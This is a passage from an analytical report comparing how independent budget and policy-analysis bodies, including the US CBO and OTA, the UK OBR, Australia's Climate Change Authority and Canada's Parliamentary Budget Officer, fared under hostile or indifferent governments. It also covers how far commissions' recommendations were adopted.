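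The budget rules therefore delayed the bill by about three weeks but did not stop it. Any larger effect came through publicity. The Senate wrote its own versions, and the last one that July, a much narrower repeal, failed by 49 votes to 51 when three Republicans joined the Democrats. The coverage estimates probably made it harder for moderate Republicans to vote yes, but conservatives had helped to block the first House vote because they thought the bill kept too much of the 2010 law. The clearest sign that a senator treated the score as a condition for voting came in September, when Senator John McCain, one of the three, refused to support another version partly because a full CBO score would not be ready in time.

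The estimate was also probably too high, which would have misled legislators who relied on it. The CBO projected 14 million more uninsured people in 2018, mostly because of the abolition of penalties for going without insurance. Congress reduced those penalties to zero in a separate law in December 2017, and in 2018 the CBO cut its estimate of the effect of doing so by about a third.

### The 2025 tax act and the choice of baseline

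In 2017 Republicans also cut taxes through reconciliation. To keep within the Byrd rule, they made many of the cuts expire at the end of 2025. When they later moved to make the cuts permanent, the cost depended on the baseline used to measure it.

Suppose a tax cut costs $100 a year and is due to expire next year. Extending it is scored as costing $100 a year under a "current law" baseline, which assumes it will expire, and nothing under a "current policy" baseline, which assumes it will continue. Roll Call's *Current policy debate dogs budget reconciliation efforts* (2025) describes current law as the CBO's statutory scoring method for 40 years.

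The Senate majority measured the cost of the tax cuts against a current-policy baseline. American Action Forum calculated in *Unpacking the Senate's Updated Budget Resolution* that this hid $3.8 trillion of the cost. The CBO scored the bill against both current policy and current law. Its director, Phillip Swagel (2025), gave the results for the tax provisions in *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, a letter to the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports the totals for the whole bill.

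| Estimate for 2025–2034 | Current law | Current policy for taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Tax part of the bill | Adds nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits | Reduces deficits by $0.3 trillion |
| Whole bill | Adds nearly $3.3 trillion | Reduces deficits by $0.5 trillion |
| Does the tax part add to deficits after 2034? | Yes | No |

The last row determined whether the bill's tax provisions complied with the Byrd rule. According to The Hill's *Democrats fail to overturn ruling that tax cuts in GOP megabill*, Republicans would have had to rewrite large parts of the bill if the usual baseline had applied.

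The majority settled the matter with an unusual manoeuvre, recorded in the Congressional Record (2025). John Thune, the Republican leader, raised a point of order against his own party's text. The presiding officer, also a Republican, cited section 312 and ruled that the chair must rely on the Budget Committee, speaking through its chairman. The chairman, Lindsey Graham, saw no violation, so the objection failed. When Democrats asked whether the Senate had ever enforced these rules in reconciliation with a baseline other than current law, the presiding officer said it had not.

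On 30 June 2025, senators upheld the chair in two votes of 53 to 47 (Senate Periodical Press Gallery, *Monday, June 30th, 2025*, 2025). One vote was on an appeal that relied on Swagel's letter, according to The Hill.

Republicans had some reasonable arguments. Graham told the Senate that earlier chairmen had changed baselines for a farm bill in 2008 and a children's programme in 2022, according to the Congressional Record. Thune pointed out that the Obama administration had used a current policy baseline in 2012 when it sought to extend tax cuts. Current policy can also be the better forecast, since Congress often extends expiring tax cuts. But the majority used it only for the taxes and kept current law for the rest of the bill, including the health provisions. The majority had also benefited from the current law baseline in 2017, when the expiry date made the original cuts look cheaper.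 As a result, the cost of continuing the cuts after 2025 was not counted against either act.

Graham also said that the parliamentarian had left the baseline to the chairman. A source told The Hill that Democrats never got a ruling on the substance because Republicans refused to join them in a meeting with the parliamentarian. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Congressional Republicans Take Dangerous Step Towards Ending Budget Enforcement* had suggested in April that Republicans dropped a plan to seek her approval because they expected to lose.

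The Senate majority bypassed the cost estimate without weakening the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which produced it. The CBO still published both estimates, and its director answered a critic's questions in writing before the vote. The guarantee of analysis survived, but the analysis's effect on Senate procedure depended on 53 senators agreeing to be bound by it.

The Senate kept enforcing its other budget rules. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) records that the chair upheld an objection to three lines of the 2025 bill that contained only its short title, "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". In 2026 the parliamentarian found that money connected with a new White House ballroom broke the Byrd rule, and this finding helped to stall another reconciliation bill, according to Ballotpedia's *Senate moves reconciliation 2.0 to the floor for debate after stalled negotiations* (2026).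 Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Thursday, June 4, 2026* (2026) lists a 53–46 vote to waive a budget objection to an amendment about the ballroom, which failed because it needed 60 votes. The majority could have overridden the rules in these cases too, but it did not.

The CBO estimated that the 2025 Senate bill would leave 11.8 million more people uninsured by 2034, about half the 2017 figure, according to the Associated Press (2025). Three Republican senators voted against the bill, the same number as in the decisive vote of 2017, but it passed because the party now had 53 seats instead of 52 and the vice president could break the tie. With margins this small, the outcome of either vote is weak evidence about how much the score mattered.

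### The 2022 mini-budget

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year by 2026–27, funded by borrowing. The government had also promised energy subsidies that the Treasury expected to cost about £60 billion in their first six months. The OBR had sent Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it for the new measures, but he did not request an update.

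He broke no law, because the 2011 act let the chancellor choose the dates of the OBR's forecasts.

The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on 26 September. Yields on 30-year government bonds, the return investors demand for lending to the state, rose by more than a percentage point within days. On 28 September the Bank of England began emergency bond purchases. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October, and his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation that week. The OBR published its next forecast in November. Richard Hughes, then its chair, told the Treasury Committee in February 2026 that the forecast ran to only 60 pages because the office had to produce it so quickly.

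There are several explanations for the market reaction, and they do not exclude one another.

- **The policy:** investors expected much more borrowing at a time of high inflation, so they expected higher interest rates.
- **The missing forecast:** investors could not see an independent estimate of the cost, and took its absence as a sign that the government had something to hide or would ignore advice. The dismissal of the Treasury's top official two weeks earlier pointed the same way.
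- **Pension funds:** many pension schemes had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When prices fell, lenders demanded more collateral, so the funds had to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further.
- **World markets:** interest rates were rising in many countries, and the Bank of England had just confirmed plans to sell some of its own bonds.

Bank of England staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in bond prices. The timing supports this, because long-term yields fell by about a percentage point on the day the Bank stepped in, when the tax cuts were still government policy and there was no forecast. But the funds were reacting to an earlier fall in prices, which was partly a response to the mini-budget.

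The effect of the missing forecast is much harder to isolate. A published forecast would have shown higher debt, so it might have alarmed investors too. On 10 October Kwarteng moved the forecast forward from 23 November to 31 October, and long-term yields still rose that day, though investors were also worried about the end of the Bank of England's bond purchases. A forecast might have had its main effect before publication, because a chancellor who has to publish the OBR's forecast alongside a budget sees the likely figures in advance and can shrink the package before announcing it.

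The Labour government elected in 2024 passed the Budget Responsibility Act that September. The Treasury must now ask the OBR for an assessment before a minister announces any measure, or combination of measures, that is "fiscally significant". The charter that accompanies the 2011 act sets the threshold at 1 percent of GDP, roughly £28 billion. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce an assessment as soon as it can. Temporary responses to emergencies are exempt. A minister told the Commons in December 2025 that this "fiscal lock" meant the OBR could never again be sidelined, according to the record on Parallel Parliament.

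The act would have covered the tax cuts of 2022, which were well above 1 percent of GDP. It would probably have exempted the energy subsidies, which were the larger cost in the first year. It does not let the OBR veto an announcement, so a chancellor as determined as Kwarteng could still go ahead, but would be breaking the law rather than using a gap in it. The threshold has a weakness like the American one, because it is set in the charter and a government with a majority could raise it without passing a new act. No government hostile to the OBR has yet tested the lock.

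### Analysis without a place in procedure

The OBR's work gets much less attention when it is not tied to a decision, even though the same staff produce it with the same legal protection. It publishes its forecast with the budget, and the chancellor must respond to it in the tax and spending plans. Its report on long-term fiscal risks is not tied to any such decision. Hughes told the committee in February that the government's first reply to this report ran to more than 100 pages, but that recent replies had been a "cursory" 10 to 20, with no debate in Parliament.

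In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) from 19 May, Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, said that the office's 30-year projections attract attention only sometimes, depending on the politics. He thought some official reaction to the OBR's long-term report would help. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch CPB, also favoured trying it but warned that a formal debate could be empty. The Dutch parliament had created a special day to debate the government's past results, and it "kind of fizzled out".

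Van Geest described how analysis can enter decisions without a procedural rule. The CPB reduces its 50-year projections to one figure, the amount by which the government would have to adjust the budget today for every generation to get about the same benefits. This gives politicians something to act on, and van Geest said it had helped the case for raising the pension age. The CPB also used publication to change how governments treated its forecasts. When ministers leaked an unpublished forecast, the CPB immediately published it in full. It later began routinely publishing in August, before the budget measures were final, whereas in Britain the chancellor sets the date.

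A forceful organisation with a strong reputation can therefore do without some legal rights, but most bodies lack that standing. Tom Josephs, a member of the committee that runs the OBR, told MPs that fiscal bodies abroad that only comment on official forecasts are "not really listened to, frankly".

### Does a mandatory score narrow the debate?

Ministers who need a good score may choose policies that score well over more effective ones. Chote notes that some critics accuse the OBR of thwarting ministers' legitimate ambitions, and several features of scoring make this possible.

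One problem is that the OBR's main forecast covers five years, while a new railway or a better school may take longer to raise output. The CBO uses ten years, which Elmendorf preferred, but legislators can exploit that window too, as they did with the expiring tax cuts of 2017. The National Taxpayers Union (2024), a US group that campaigns for lower taxes, argued that lawmakers know the scoring rules well and use them to get a favourable score.

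The OBR also applies a minimum size, counting a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if it would change output by at least 0.1 percent by the fifth year. Josephs said that small measures had taken up a lot of staff time and that many of their effects vanished when governments did not deliver the measures as planned. Elmendorf pointed out a drawback of any such cut-off, which is that the slightly smaller of two similar infrastructure policies can be counted as having no effect.

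A third problem is lobbying. Yuan Yang, a Labour MP, cited an account by Hunt's former chief of staff in which the chancellor's team, hoping for a better forecast, brought the Chief Medical Officer to a meeting with the OBR to discuss muscle and joint disorders. David Miles, Josephs' colleague, denied that most contact with departments was like this. But he said it would be bad if the Treasury's best people spent their time trying to persuade the OBR instead of advising the chancellor, and that there was a danger of having "moved a little way down that road".

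Elmendorf's main reply was that a score gives influence, not power. When congressional leaders asked him whether they could do something, he told them it was up to them. Miles agreed, saying that a chancellor should sometimes call the OBR too pessimistic and go ahead anyway, and he wanted this to happen more often. In saying so he partly conceded the objection, since it implies that chancellors treat the OBR's number as final.

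The two former heads also thought that an office can widen the debate. The CBO publishes lists of policy options with their estimated effects. The CPB publishes booklets called *Promising policies*, which translate economic research into measures that parties could adopt, and it tries to include something for every kind of party. An office can also report that a type of spending, such as research, tends to raise growth even when it can't estimate the effect of a particular programme. The OBR would probably need a change in the law to publish policy options, because it is not allowed to consider alternative policies.

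Much of the narrowing in Britain seems to come from the fiscal rules rather than the forecast. Miles said that a forecast £5 billion on the right side of the government's target might mean a 51 percent chance of meeting it, and one £5 billion on the wrong side a 49 percent chance. Ministers and newspapers treat the first as a pass and the second as a failure. The act encourages this by requiring the OBR to say whether the government is more likely than not to meet its targets. Elmendorf suggested building a margin into the target itself. Van Geest doubted that replacing numbers with colours or arrows would help. When the CPB used arrows in its last manifesto costings, parties soon worked out the smallest change that would turn an arrow upwards.

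The 2017 health bill is evidence against the strong form of the objection, because the CBO's score included the number of uninsured people, which the budget rules ignore. But that number entered the debate only because it affected federal spending. The score included no figure for illness or deaths, and the CBO would have produced no comparable number for a bill that harmed people without changing the budget.

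## How bodies survived or died under hostile governments

In September 2013 a new Australian government set out to close two climate bodies created by its Labor predecessor, only one of which had a founding act. The same minister acted against both on the same day, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of how well a statute protects a body that ministers dislike.

### Australia's two climate bodies

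Labor set up the Climate Commission without legislation in 2011 to explain climate science to the public. Its head, the scientist Tim Flannery, learned of its closure in a phone call from the environment minister, Greg Hunt, on the Abbott government's second day in office. According to SBS's *Abbott abolishes Climate Commission*, the Commission had published 27 reports and held more than 20 public forums on a budget of A$5 million over four years.

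Hunt also signed a brief that day to close the Climate Change Authority, which advised on emissions targets. The Authority had its own act, so he needed parliament to agree. The Australian Senate committee report *Institutions under the Clean Energy Package* records that the House of Representatives passed an abolition bill in November 2013 and the Senate rejected it on 3 March 2014. The Senate vote was 38 to 32, according to Regfollower.

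The House passed a second bill to abolish the Authority that June. By then a small party led by the businessman Clive Palmer was about to gain decisive votes in the Senate. Palmer agreed to vote to repeal Labor's carbon tax but not to abolish the Authority, and he persuaded the government to extend the Authority's funding, according to Authority member Clive Hamilton in The Conversation's *Ignored by government, shrunk by resignations*. The second bill lapsed in April 2016, according to the Parliament of Australia.

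The act delayed the Authority's closure, and the Senate, which the government did not control, prevented it. With a majority in both chambers, ministers could probably have closed the Authority within months. Instead, they shrank it by other means. The figures below come from the Senate committee, Hamilton, the Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2018–19*, the Australian Parliamentary Budget Office's costing of Labor's plans, *Restore the role of the Climate Change Authority* (2022), Renew Economy's budget coverage and a statement by the Climate Change Authority (2022).

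| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 32 | Budget of A$6.3 million |
| 2015 | About 25 | – |
| June 2019 | 7 | Spending of A$1.9 million in the year |
| Mid-2022 | 10 | – |
| 2022–23 | 38 planned | A$42.6 million extra over four years |

Four of the Authority's members resigned after the change of government, and more than a year later Hunt had not replaced them. Its chair, Bernie Fraser, a former central bank governor, resigned in 2015. Parliament removed the Authority's duty to review emissions targets and progress towards them through amendments in 2014 and 2015, according to WordDisk's *Climate Change Authority*. By 2018–19 almost all its income came from the environment department, whose policies it assessed. Abolishing the Authority remained government policy until the 2019 budget.

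In 2021 the government appointed Grant King chair of the Climate Change Authority. He had run the gas and electricity company Origin Energy for 16 years. The Australia Institute's *What's next for the Climate Change Authority* (2022) quotes critics who called the appointment a "win for fossil fuels". Ioannidou and colleagues found the same use of appointments in central banks, and the Authority's act did not prevent it.

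The Authority also lost influence, but not all of it. In 2014 it had recommended cutting emissions by 40 to 60 percent from 2000 levels by 2030. The government's pledge the following year was equivalent to 19 to 22 percent, about half the Authority's minimum. Hamilton nonetheless thought that the Authority's targets had become the benchmark for judging the government's, and the Authority reported that the press was still citing its targets before the 2019 election.

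The government also kept answering the Authority because the act required it to. In July 2019 it replied to a review of the national emissions reporting scheme, accepting 11 of 20 recommendations in full, one in part and one in principle, and "noting" the other seven. Those it accepted mostly concerned the scheme's administration. So a duty to reply can survive years of hostility, at least on questions that carry little political risk for ministers.

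Labor returned to office in 2022 and rebuilt the Authority within months. The Climate Change Authority's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022) describes its new duties under the Climate Change Act 2022, including advice on future targets. In September 2025 the Authority recommended cutting emissions by 62 to 70 percent from 2005 levels by 2035 (Climate Change Authority, *2035 Targets Advice report released*, 2025), and the government adopted that range (Down To Earth, *Australia pledges 62-70% cut in emissions by 2035*, 2025). This match may overstate the Authority's influence, because it had first suggested 65 to 75 percent (The Fiji Times, *Australia announces lower than expected 2035 emissions reduction target of 62%-70%*), and it's hard to tell whether new analysis or a sense of what ministers would accept brought the figure down.

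The statute kept the Authority in existence for nine hostile years, but how much governments used its main advice depended on which party was in power. Its survival still helped, because Labor could put money and staff into an organisation that already had legal powers. The Commission's team relaunched as a charity, the Climate Council, which runs on donations. It continued to speak publicly but lost any official standing.

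### Cutting off the money

A US agency normally depends on a law that creates it and sets its tasks, and on a spending law that Congress passes every year. Repealing the law that created it takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. To stop its money, Congress only has to leave the agency out of the next spending bill.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the likely effects of new technologies for Congress. A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party, oversaw it. It had 143 staff at the end, according to FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*. The OTA closed in 1995, when Republicans had just won control of both chambers, promising a smaller government, and wanted to begin with Congress's own budget.

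The yearly bill to fund Congress contained nothing for the OTA when it reached the House floor in June 1995. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), describes a very contentious debate. Another AIP newsletter puts the office's budget at $22 million, out of $2.4 billion for the legislative branch. Senate leaders wanted to cut the $2.4 billion by $200 million, and closing the OTA would provide about a ninth of that saving.

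The House narrowly voted to keep the OTA but cut its budget by about a third and move its work to the Library of Congress, according to Sternberg's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress*. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 to set aside an amendment to save the office, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close it. After that, members could only accept or reject the whole spending bill, so anyone who wanted to save the OTA had to vote against funding for all of Congress, according to AIP's *Recent Developments and Updates* (1995).

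The office closed on 29 September. Houghton (1995), a Republican, praised its "objective, thorough analysis" in *In Memoriam*. Some of his colleagues had resented its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s, and others complained that its studies took too long. It is hard to say how far the closure was an attack on unwelcome analysis and how far it was simply an easy way to save money.

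Congress never repealed the 1972 act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* notes that the OTA still exists in statute, so reopening it would require only funding. Supporters have repeatedly tried to win that funding in the House.

| Year | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 115 | 252 | 31% |
| 2014 | 164 | 248 | 40% |
| 2017 | 191 | 236 | 45% |
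| 2018 | 195 | 217 | 47% |

The 2004 figures come from AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) and concern an amendment to add scientific staff who would do part of the OTA's former work. The last two votes are from Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018). The 2014 and 2018 amendments asked for $2.5 million, about a ninth of the OTA's old budget. Members voted mostly along party lines, but in 2014 nine Republicans voted for the money and 31 Democrats voted against it, according to io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science*.

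In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, included $6 million for the OTA in its spending bill, but the final law left it out. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a larger science and technology team. This probably weakened the case for reopening the OTA, because Congress now had another source of advice on science and technology.

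The Administrative Conference of the United States also lost its funding in 1995, but it reopened in 2010. It is a small agency, created by an act of 1964, that studies how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and recommends improvements. Congress again left the act in place when it stopped the funding. In 2004 two Supreme Court justices who often disagreed, Antonin Scalia and Stephen Breyer, testified in favour of bringing the agency back. Congress authorized funding for it again that year but did not provide any until 2009.

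Both agencies kept their statutes, so the statutes cannot explain why only one was revived. The Conference was much cheaper, its subject was drier, and it had admirers in both parties. Leaving an act in place makes revival legally simple, but supporters still have to win the political argument they lost when the funding stopped.

### Repealing or rewriting the law

Hungary's parliament dismantled the country's Fiscal Council less than two years after it began work. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in the 2010 election, enough to change any law and the constitution. That autumn the Council, led by the economist György Kopits, criticised the government's plans for the 2011 budget. Parliament withdrew most of the Council's funding, and its analysts lost their jobs.

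A new act then rebuilt the Council with three members: the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office, and a chair appointed by the country's president. It has almost no analysts of its own. The new constitution gave it the power to block the budget, so it is formally far stronger than the body it replaced. Its critics doubt that members who owe their posts to the governing party's majority will often use the veto.

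A 2020 presentation by Scherie Nicol of the OECD used Hungary as its cautionary example and concluded that a watchdog's resources need protection from political interference. That lesson is sound but limited, because a two-thirds majority could have repealed a budget guarantee just as easily. Any list that goes by name would still count Hungary's Fiscal Council as a survivor, but by 2023 it was among the institutions that scored lowest on independence and press coverage in Casey's index for the OECD.

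New Zealand's Productivity Commission had a statutory mandate, but this delayed its closure by only about three months. The Commission was established by an act of 2010 and ran long inquiries into subjects such as housing and the future of work. The coalition that took office in November 2023 agreed to close it and spend the money on a new Ministry for Regulation. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, where the coalition had a majority, so the repeal passed quickly and the Commission had shut by the end of February 2024.

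ACT, the small free-market party that wanted the new ministry, had helped to create the Commission. Some on the right thought it had drifted leftwards under a chair appointed by Labour. But its abolition was at least partly a change of priorities, and a body can lose its statute because a government wants its budget for something else.

Canada's National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy lasted longer under a government that disliked its advice. It began in 1988 and got its own act in 1993. It brought together business people, environmentalists and academics, and published several reports recommending a price on carbon emissions. Stephen Harper's Conservatives, who opposed carbon taxes, came to power in 2006 but had only a minority in the House of Commons until May 2011.

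Canada's Conservative government announced in its March 2012 budget, less than a year after winning a majority, that it would close the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy. Ministers first argued that the internet, universities and think tanks now provided similar analysis. The foreign minister, John Baird, was blunter, asking why taxpayers should pay for more than ten reports promoting a carbon tax that Canadians had rejected. Parliament repealed the Round Table's founding act through a budget bill of more than 400 pages that amended about 70 laws, and the body closed in March 2013.

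In the theory section's example, repealing an act was politically difficult for the government. The Canadian government made it easier by putting the repeal in a large budget bill. Few voters follow a single clause in a bill that size, and no member of the governing party could oppose the repeal without opposing the budget.

An act seems to protect a body for about as long as its opponents lack the votes to repeal it. The timing in these cases fits Keefer and Stasavage's argument about central banks. Australia's Authority survived where the government needed votes from other parties. The Canadian Round Table survived five years of minority government, then closed within two years of the government winning a majority. In Hungary and New Zealand, where the government had a majority in a single chamber, statutory protection lasted only months.

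### Vacancies and pressure

The office of Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer survived years of disputes before 2017, but in 2026 it faced a threat from the delay in appointing a new head. Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended on 2 September 2025 with no successor chosen. The government appointed Jason Jacques, a senior member of the office, for six months. It did not advertise the permanent post until November, although the 2017 law had fixed the length of the term and the end date was known in advance.

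Jacques, the interim budget officer, soon described the government's fiscal path as "unsustainable". The opposition Conservatives wanted him to have the job permanently and claimed that the government was using the interim title to keep him under tight control. BNN Bloomberg's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer*, a Canadian Press report from days before his term ended, explained that the office cannot publish any fiscal analysis without an officer, permanent or interim.

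The interim officer's term ended on 2 March. The Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2026) reports that its new head, Annette Ryan, took up the post on 22 April, so the post was vacant for 50 days. The office was at the top of the OECD's index, and the media had mentioned its work nearly 5,000 times in the year to March. Its budget, staff and legal powers were intact during the vacancy, but there was no officer to hold those powers.

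No public evidence proves that ministers left the post empty on purpose. Governments are often slow with appointments, and the opposition had its own reasons to claim the delay was deliberate. The motive matters less for the design of a law than the lack of a deadline for the appointment, because the delay had the same effect either way. An interim officer also needs no approval from Parliament and can serve any number of consecutive terms, which the OECD thought a government could exploit.

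The same law worked better when the dispute was over data. In November 2025 five departments missed the office's deadline for information about planned spending cuts. The office used its legal power to notify the Speakers of both chambers, its staff appeared before a committee, and the departments then provided the information. But over the year, departments and state-owned companies fully answered only 72 of the office's 102 requests and did not reply to eight.

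Richard Hughes resigned as chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) on 1 December 2025, taking responsibility for the office's mistake in releasing a forecast early. On 26 November people outside the office had opened the forecast online before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, delivered the budget it accompanied. Before Hughes resigned, the OBR had also disclosed the timetable of its forecasts to MPs, which fed claims that Reeves had given too gloomy a picture of the public finances before the budget. But the early release was a serious failure regardless of that dispute.

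Rachel Reeves then took more than six months to nominate a successor, the economist Jonathan Haskel (Civil Service World, *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, 23 June 2026). The Treasury Committee approved him in July and warned the Treasury that, after such a delay, a future committee could reasonably ignore any request to move quickly.

The OBR's vacancy lasted more than four times as long as the Canadian one but did much less damage. The 2011 act gives executive responsibility to a three-person committee, and the remaining two members, David Miles and Tom Josephs, kept the office publishing. Canadian law gives all of that responsibility to one person. Spreading the power to publish across several people may therefore be a better safeguard than a deadline for appointments, which a government can miss.

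The episode also encouraged the OBR's critics, and on 12 December the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into the OBR's whole role. The committee's report, *Don't shoot the messenger* (September 2026), firmly supported the office and rejected calls for fundamental reform of its position or independence. The MPs asked for an additional ten-year forecast, which would play no part in judging the fiscal rules, and for time in Parliament to debate the report on long-term risks.

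The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, mocked the idea of the OBR as "a wielder of dark powers" and asked the new chancellor to defend it publicly. The 2011 act gives her committee a veto over the OBR's leadership. This may be one of the act's more useful provisions, because parliamentarians with a formal role in a body's appointments have a reason to notice when someone attacks it.

### Promises to repeal

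In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the UK's Climate Change Act if her party won the next election, which is due by August 2029. MPs had passed the act in 2008 with almost no votes against, and Conservative governments had run climate policy under it for years. Theresa May, who tightened the act's main target as Conservative prime minister in 2019, condemned the pledge.

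The act both sets the emissions targets and creates the Climate Change Committee. Repealing it to abolish the targets would therefore abolish the Committee too, largely regardless of the Committee's record, unless a new law kept it.

Australia's opposition has made a similar promise, but the Authority there is in a different position. In September 2026 the Coalition said it would scrap a set of climate and energy policies if it returned to power, according to Renew Economy's *Coalition vows to scrap "ideologically driven" renewable, EV and climate policies* (2026). Its eight-point plan, which Llewellyn-Smith (2026) reprinted in *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*, begins with repealing the Climate Change Act 2022 but does not mention the Authority. Repeal would presumably end the Authority's role in advising on targets, but the separate 2011 act that created it would remain.

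An analytic body with its own act can outlive the policy it was set up to assess. But parliament can remove the policy and leave the analysts with little to do, as happened to the Authority after 2014.

Neither pledge has yet led to a closure, and parties do not always keep their promises. Abolition was Australian government policy for more than five years before ministers dropped it. Even an unfulfilled pledge can do harm, because good analysts may hesitate to join an organisation that could be abolished after the next election.

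### Why the famous cases mislead

These cases are well known because politicians attacked someone in public. They leave out bodies that lapsed quietly when a minister did not renew their members, and bodies that worked undisturbed for decades. Estimating the risk to a typical body requires a list of every body in its class, not just the well-known closures.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis traced US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about 62 percent had ended by 1997. Political turnover was a main cause. Most of these agencies did not do independent analysis, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how long analytic bodies last, but it does show that government bodies often close.

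In 2010 Britain's new coalition government, which was also setting up the OBR, reviewed 901 public bodies and announced that it would abolish 192 and merge another 118, together about a third of the total. The Sustainable Development Commission, an environmental adviser without an act of its own, was among those that closed. The statutory Climate Change Committee survived, but the government supported its work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Australian one.

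Nobody seems to have published a survival rate for fiscal councils, though comparing the names in successive editions of the IMF's dataset would give an approximate one. That comparison would count Hungary's council as surviving, because it covers only names. Outright abolition looks rare, but most councils are less than 20 years old and many have faced only one or two changes of government.

The best figures on pressure short of closure come from audit offices, which check how governments have spent public money. Nearly every country has one, usually with a basis in the constitution or an act. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) draws on a 2023 survey of 166 of these offices, in which 44 percent reported interference in their budgets, including cuts and late payments, and 15 percent reported severe interference in what they chose to audit. One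 in ten heads of audit offices reported undue interference in their work. Fewer than half of the offices had full access to the information they needed, down from 70 percent in 2017.

Acute threats are much less common, or at least less often reported. Between 2018 and 2025 the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices, opened 18 cases under its scheme for responding to them. That is equivalent to a little over 1 percent of the 166 surveyed offices a year. The true rate is probably higher, since some threatened offices may not dare to come forward. But the gap between 44 percent and 1 percent suggests that governments mostly squeeze legally protected bodies rather than openly attack them.

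This is also roughly the pattern among the bodies below, where a statute usually decided which method a government used.

| Body | Legal protection | Method of attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Commission, Australia | None | Minister closed it, 2013 | Gone in a day; relaunched as a charity |
| Climate Change Authority, Australia | Own act; government must reply to reviews | Two failed repeal bills, then fewer staff, empty seats and narrower tasks | Down to 7 staff in 2019; rebuilt from 2022 |
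| Office of Technology Assessment, US | Own act; board split equally by party | Congress stopped its money, 1995 | Closed; act still in force; revivals failed |
| Administrative Conference, US | Own act | Congress stopped its money, 1995 | Closed; reopened in 2010 |
| Fiscal Council, Hungary | Own act | Funding withdrawn, then a new act, 2010–11 | Replaced by a council with a veto and few analysts |
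| Productivity Commission, New Zealand | Own act | Repeal, 2024 | Closed within about three months |
| National Round Table, Canada | Own act | Repeal inside a large budget bill, 2012 | Closed in 2013 |
| Parliamentary Budget Officer, Canada | Act with a seven-year term but no deadline for filling the post | Vacancy, possibly unintended, 2026 | No officer for 50 days, then a new appointment |
| Office for Budget Responsibility, UK | Act with a three-person committee and MPs' veto on appointments | Slow nomination and calls for reform, 2025–26 | Kept publishing; new chair approved in July 2026 |
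| Climate Change Committee, UK | Part of the act that sets emissions targets | Opposition pledge to repeal the act, 2025 | Still operating; depends on a future election |

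## What commissioned reviews and temporary commissions achieved

A temporary commission disbands after it reports, so its lasting influence depends on what happens to its recommendations. Political scientists and auditors have measured what share of such recommendations governments adopted, mostly in the United States and Britain. Their figures range from about a tenth to about a half, partly because they counted different things.

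### American commissions

In the first systematic study, Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions. According to the political scientist Jordan Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), the executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. That is a generous test, because a commission with 70 proposals can pass it if the government acts on a single important one.

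Amy Zegart found that the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340 recommendations for reforming American intelligence that commissions and similar studies made in the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She had argued in a 2004 article that presidents appoint commissions for several purposes, including gathering information and building public support, so a low adoption rate doesn't always mean failure.

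Tama studied all 51 commissions on national security that reported between 1981 and 2006. All were purely advisory and had at least one private citizen as a member. Commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch rather than Congress had created them, and if their remit was narrow. On average, the government implemented about half of the recommendations of executive-branch commissions that followed a crisis, according to ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*.

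Commissions created by Congress have a weaker record than those created by presidents, which counts against the view that a legal basis helps. *Congressional Commissions* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines them as temporary advisory bodies that Congress establishes and whose members it wholly or partly appoints. A president can create a commission just by signing an order. Tama thinks Congress's commissions do worse because they take longer to appoint and tend to be more polarised, so public attention may have moved on by the time they report. The act itself probably does no harm, but passing one and sharing out the seats takes time.

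A crisis can produce reform without a commission, which makes a commission's effect hard to isolate. Tama's best evidence that a commission can make a difference is the Robb–Silberman Commission, which President Bush appointed in 2004 after inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. It proposed bringing the FBI's intelligence and counterterrorism work into one national security service. The FBI's director opposed the idea, and the White House had not considered a change on that scale before the commission reported. The FBI created the new branch within a year. Officials often flatter the bodies they worked with, but Tama's sources included a senior FBI official who agreed that the bureau had resisted the change and that the commission had brought it about.

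### British inquiries

British ministers set up public inquiries after disasters and scandals. The Inquiries Act 2005 gives statutory inquiries the power to compel evidence, which non-statutory inquiries lack. Neither kind can compel the government to act.

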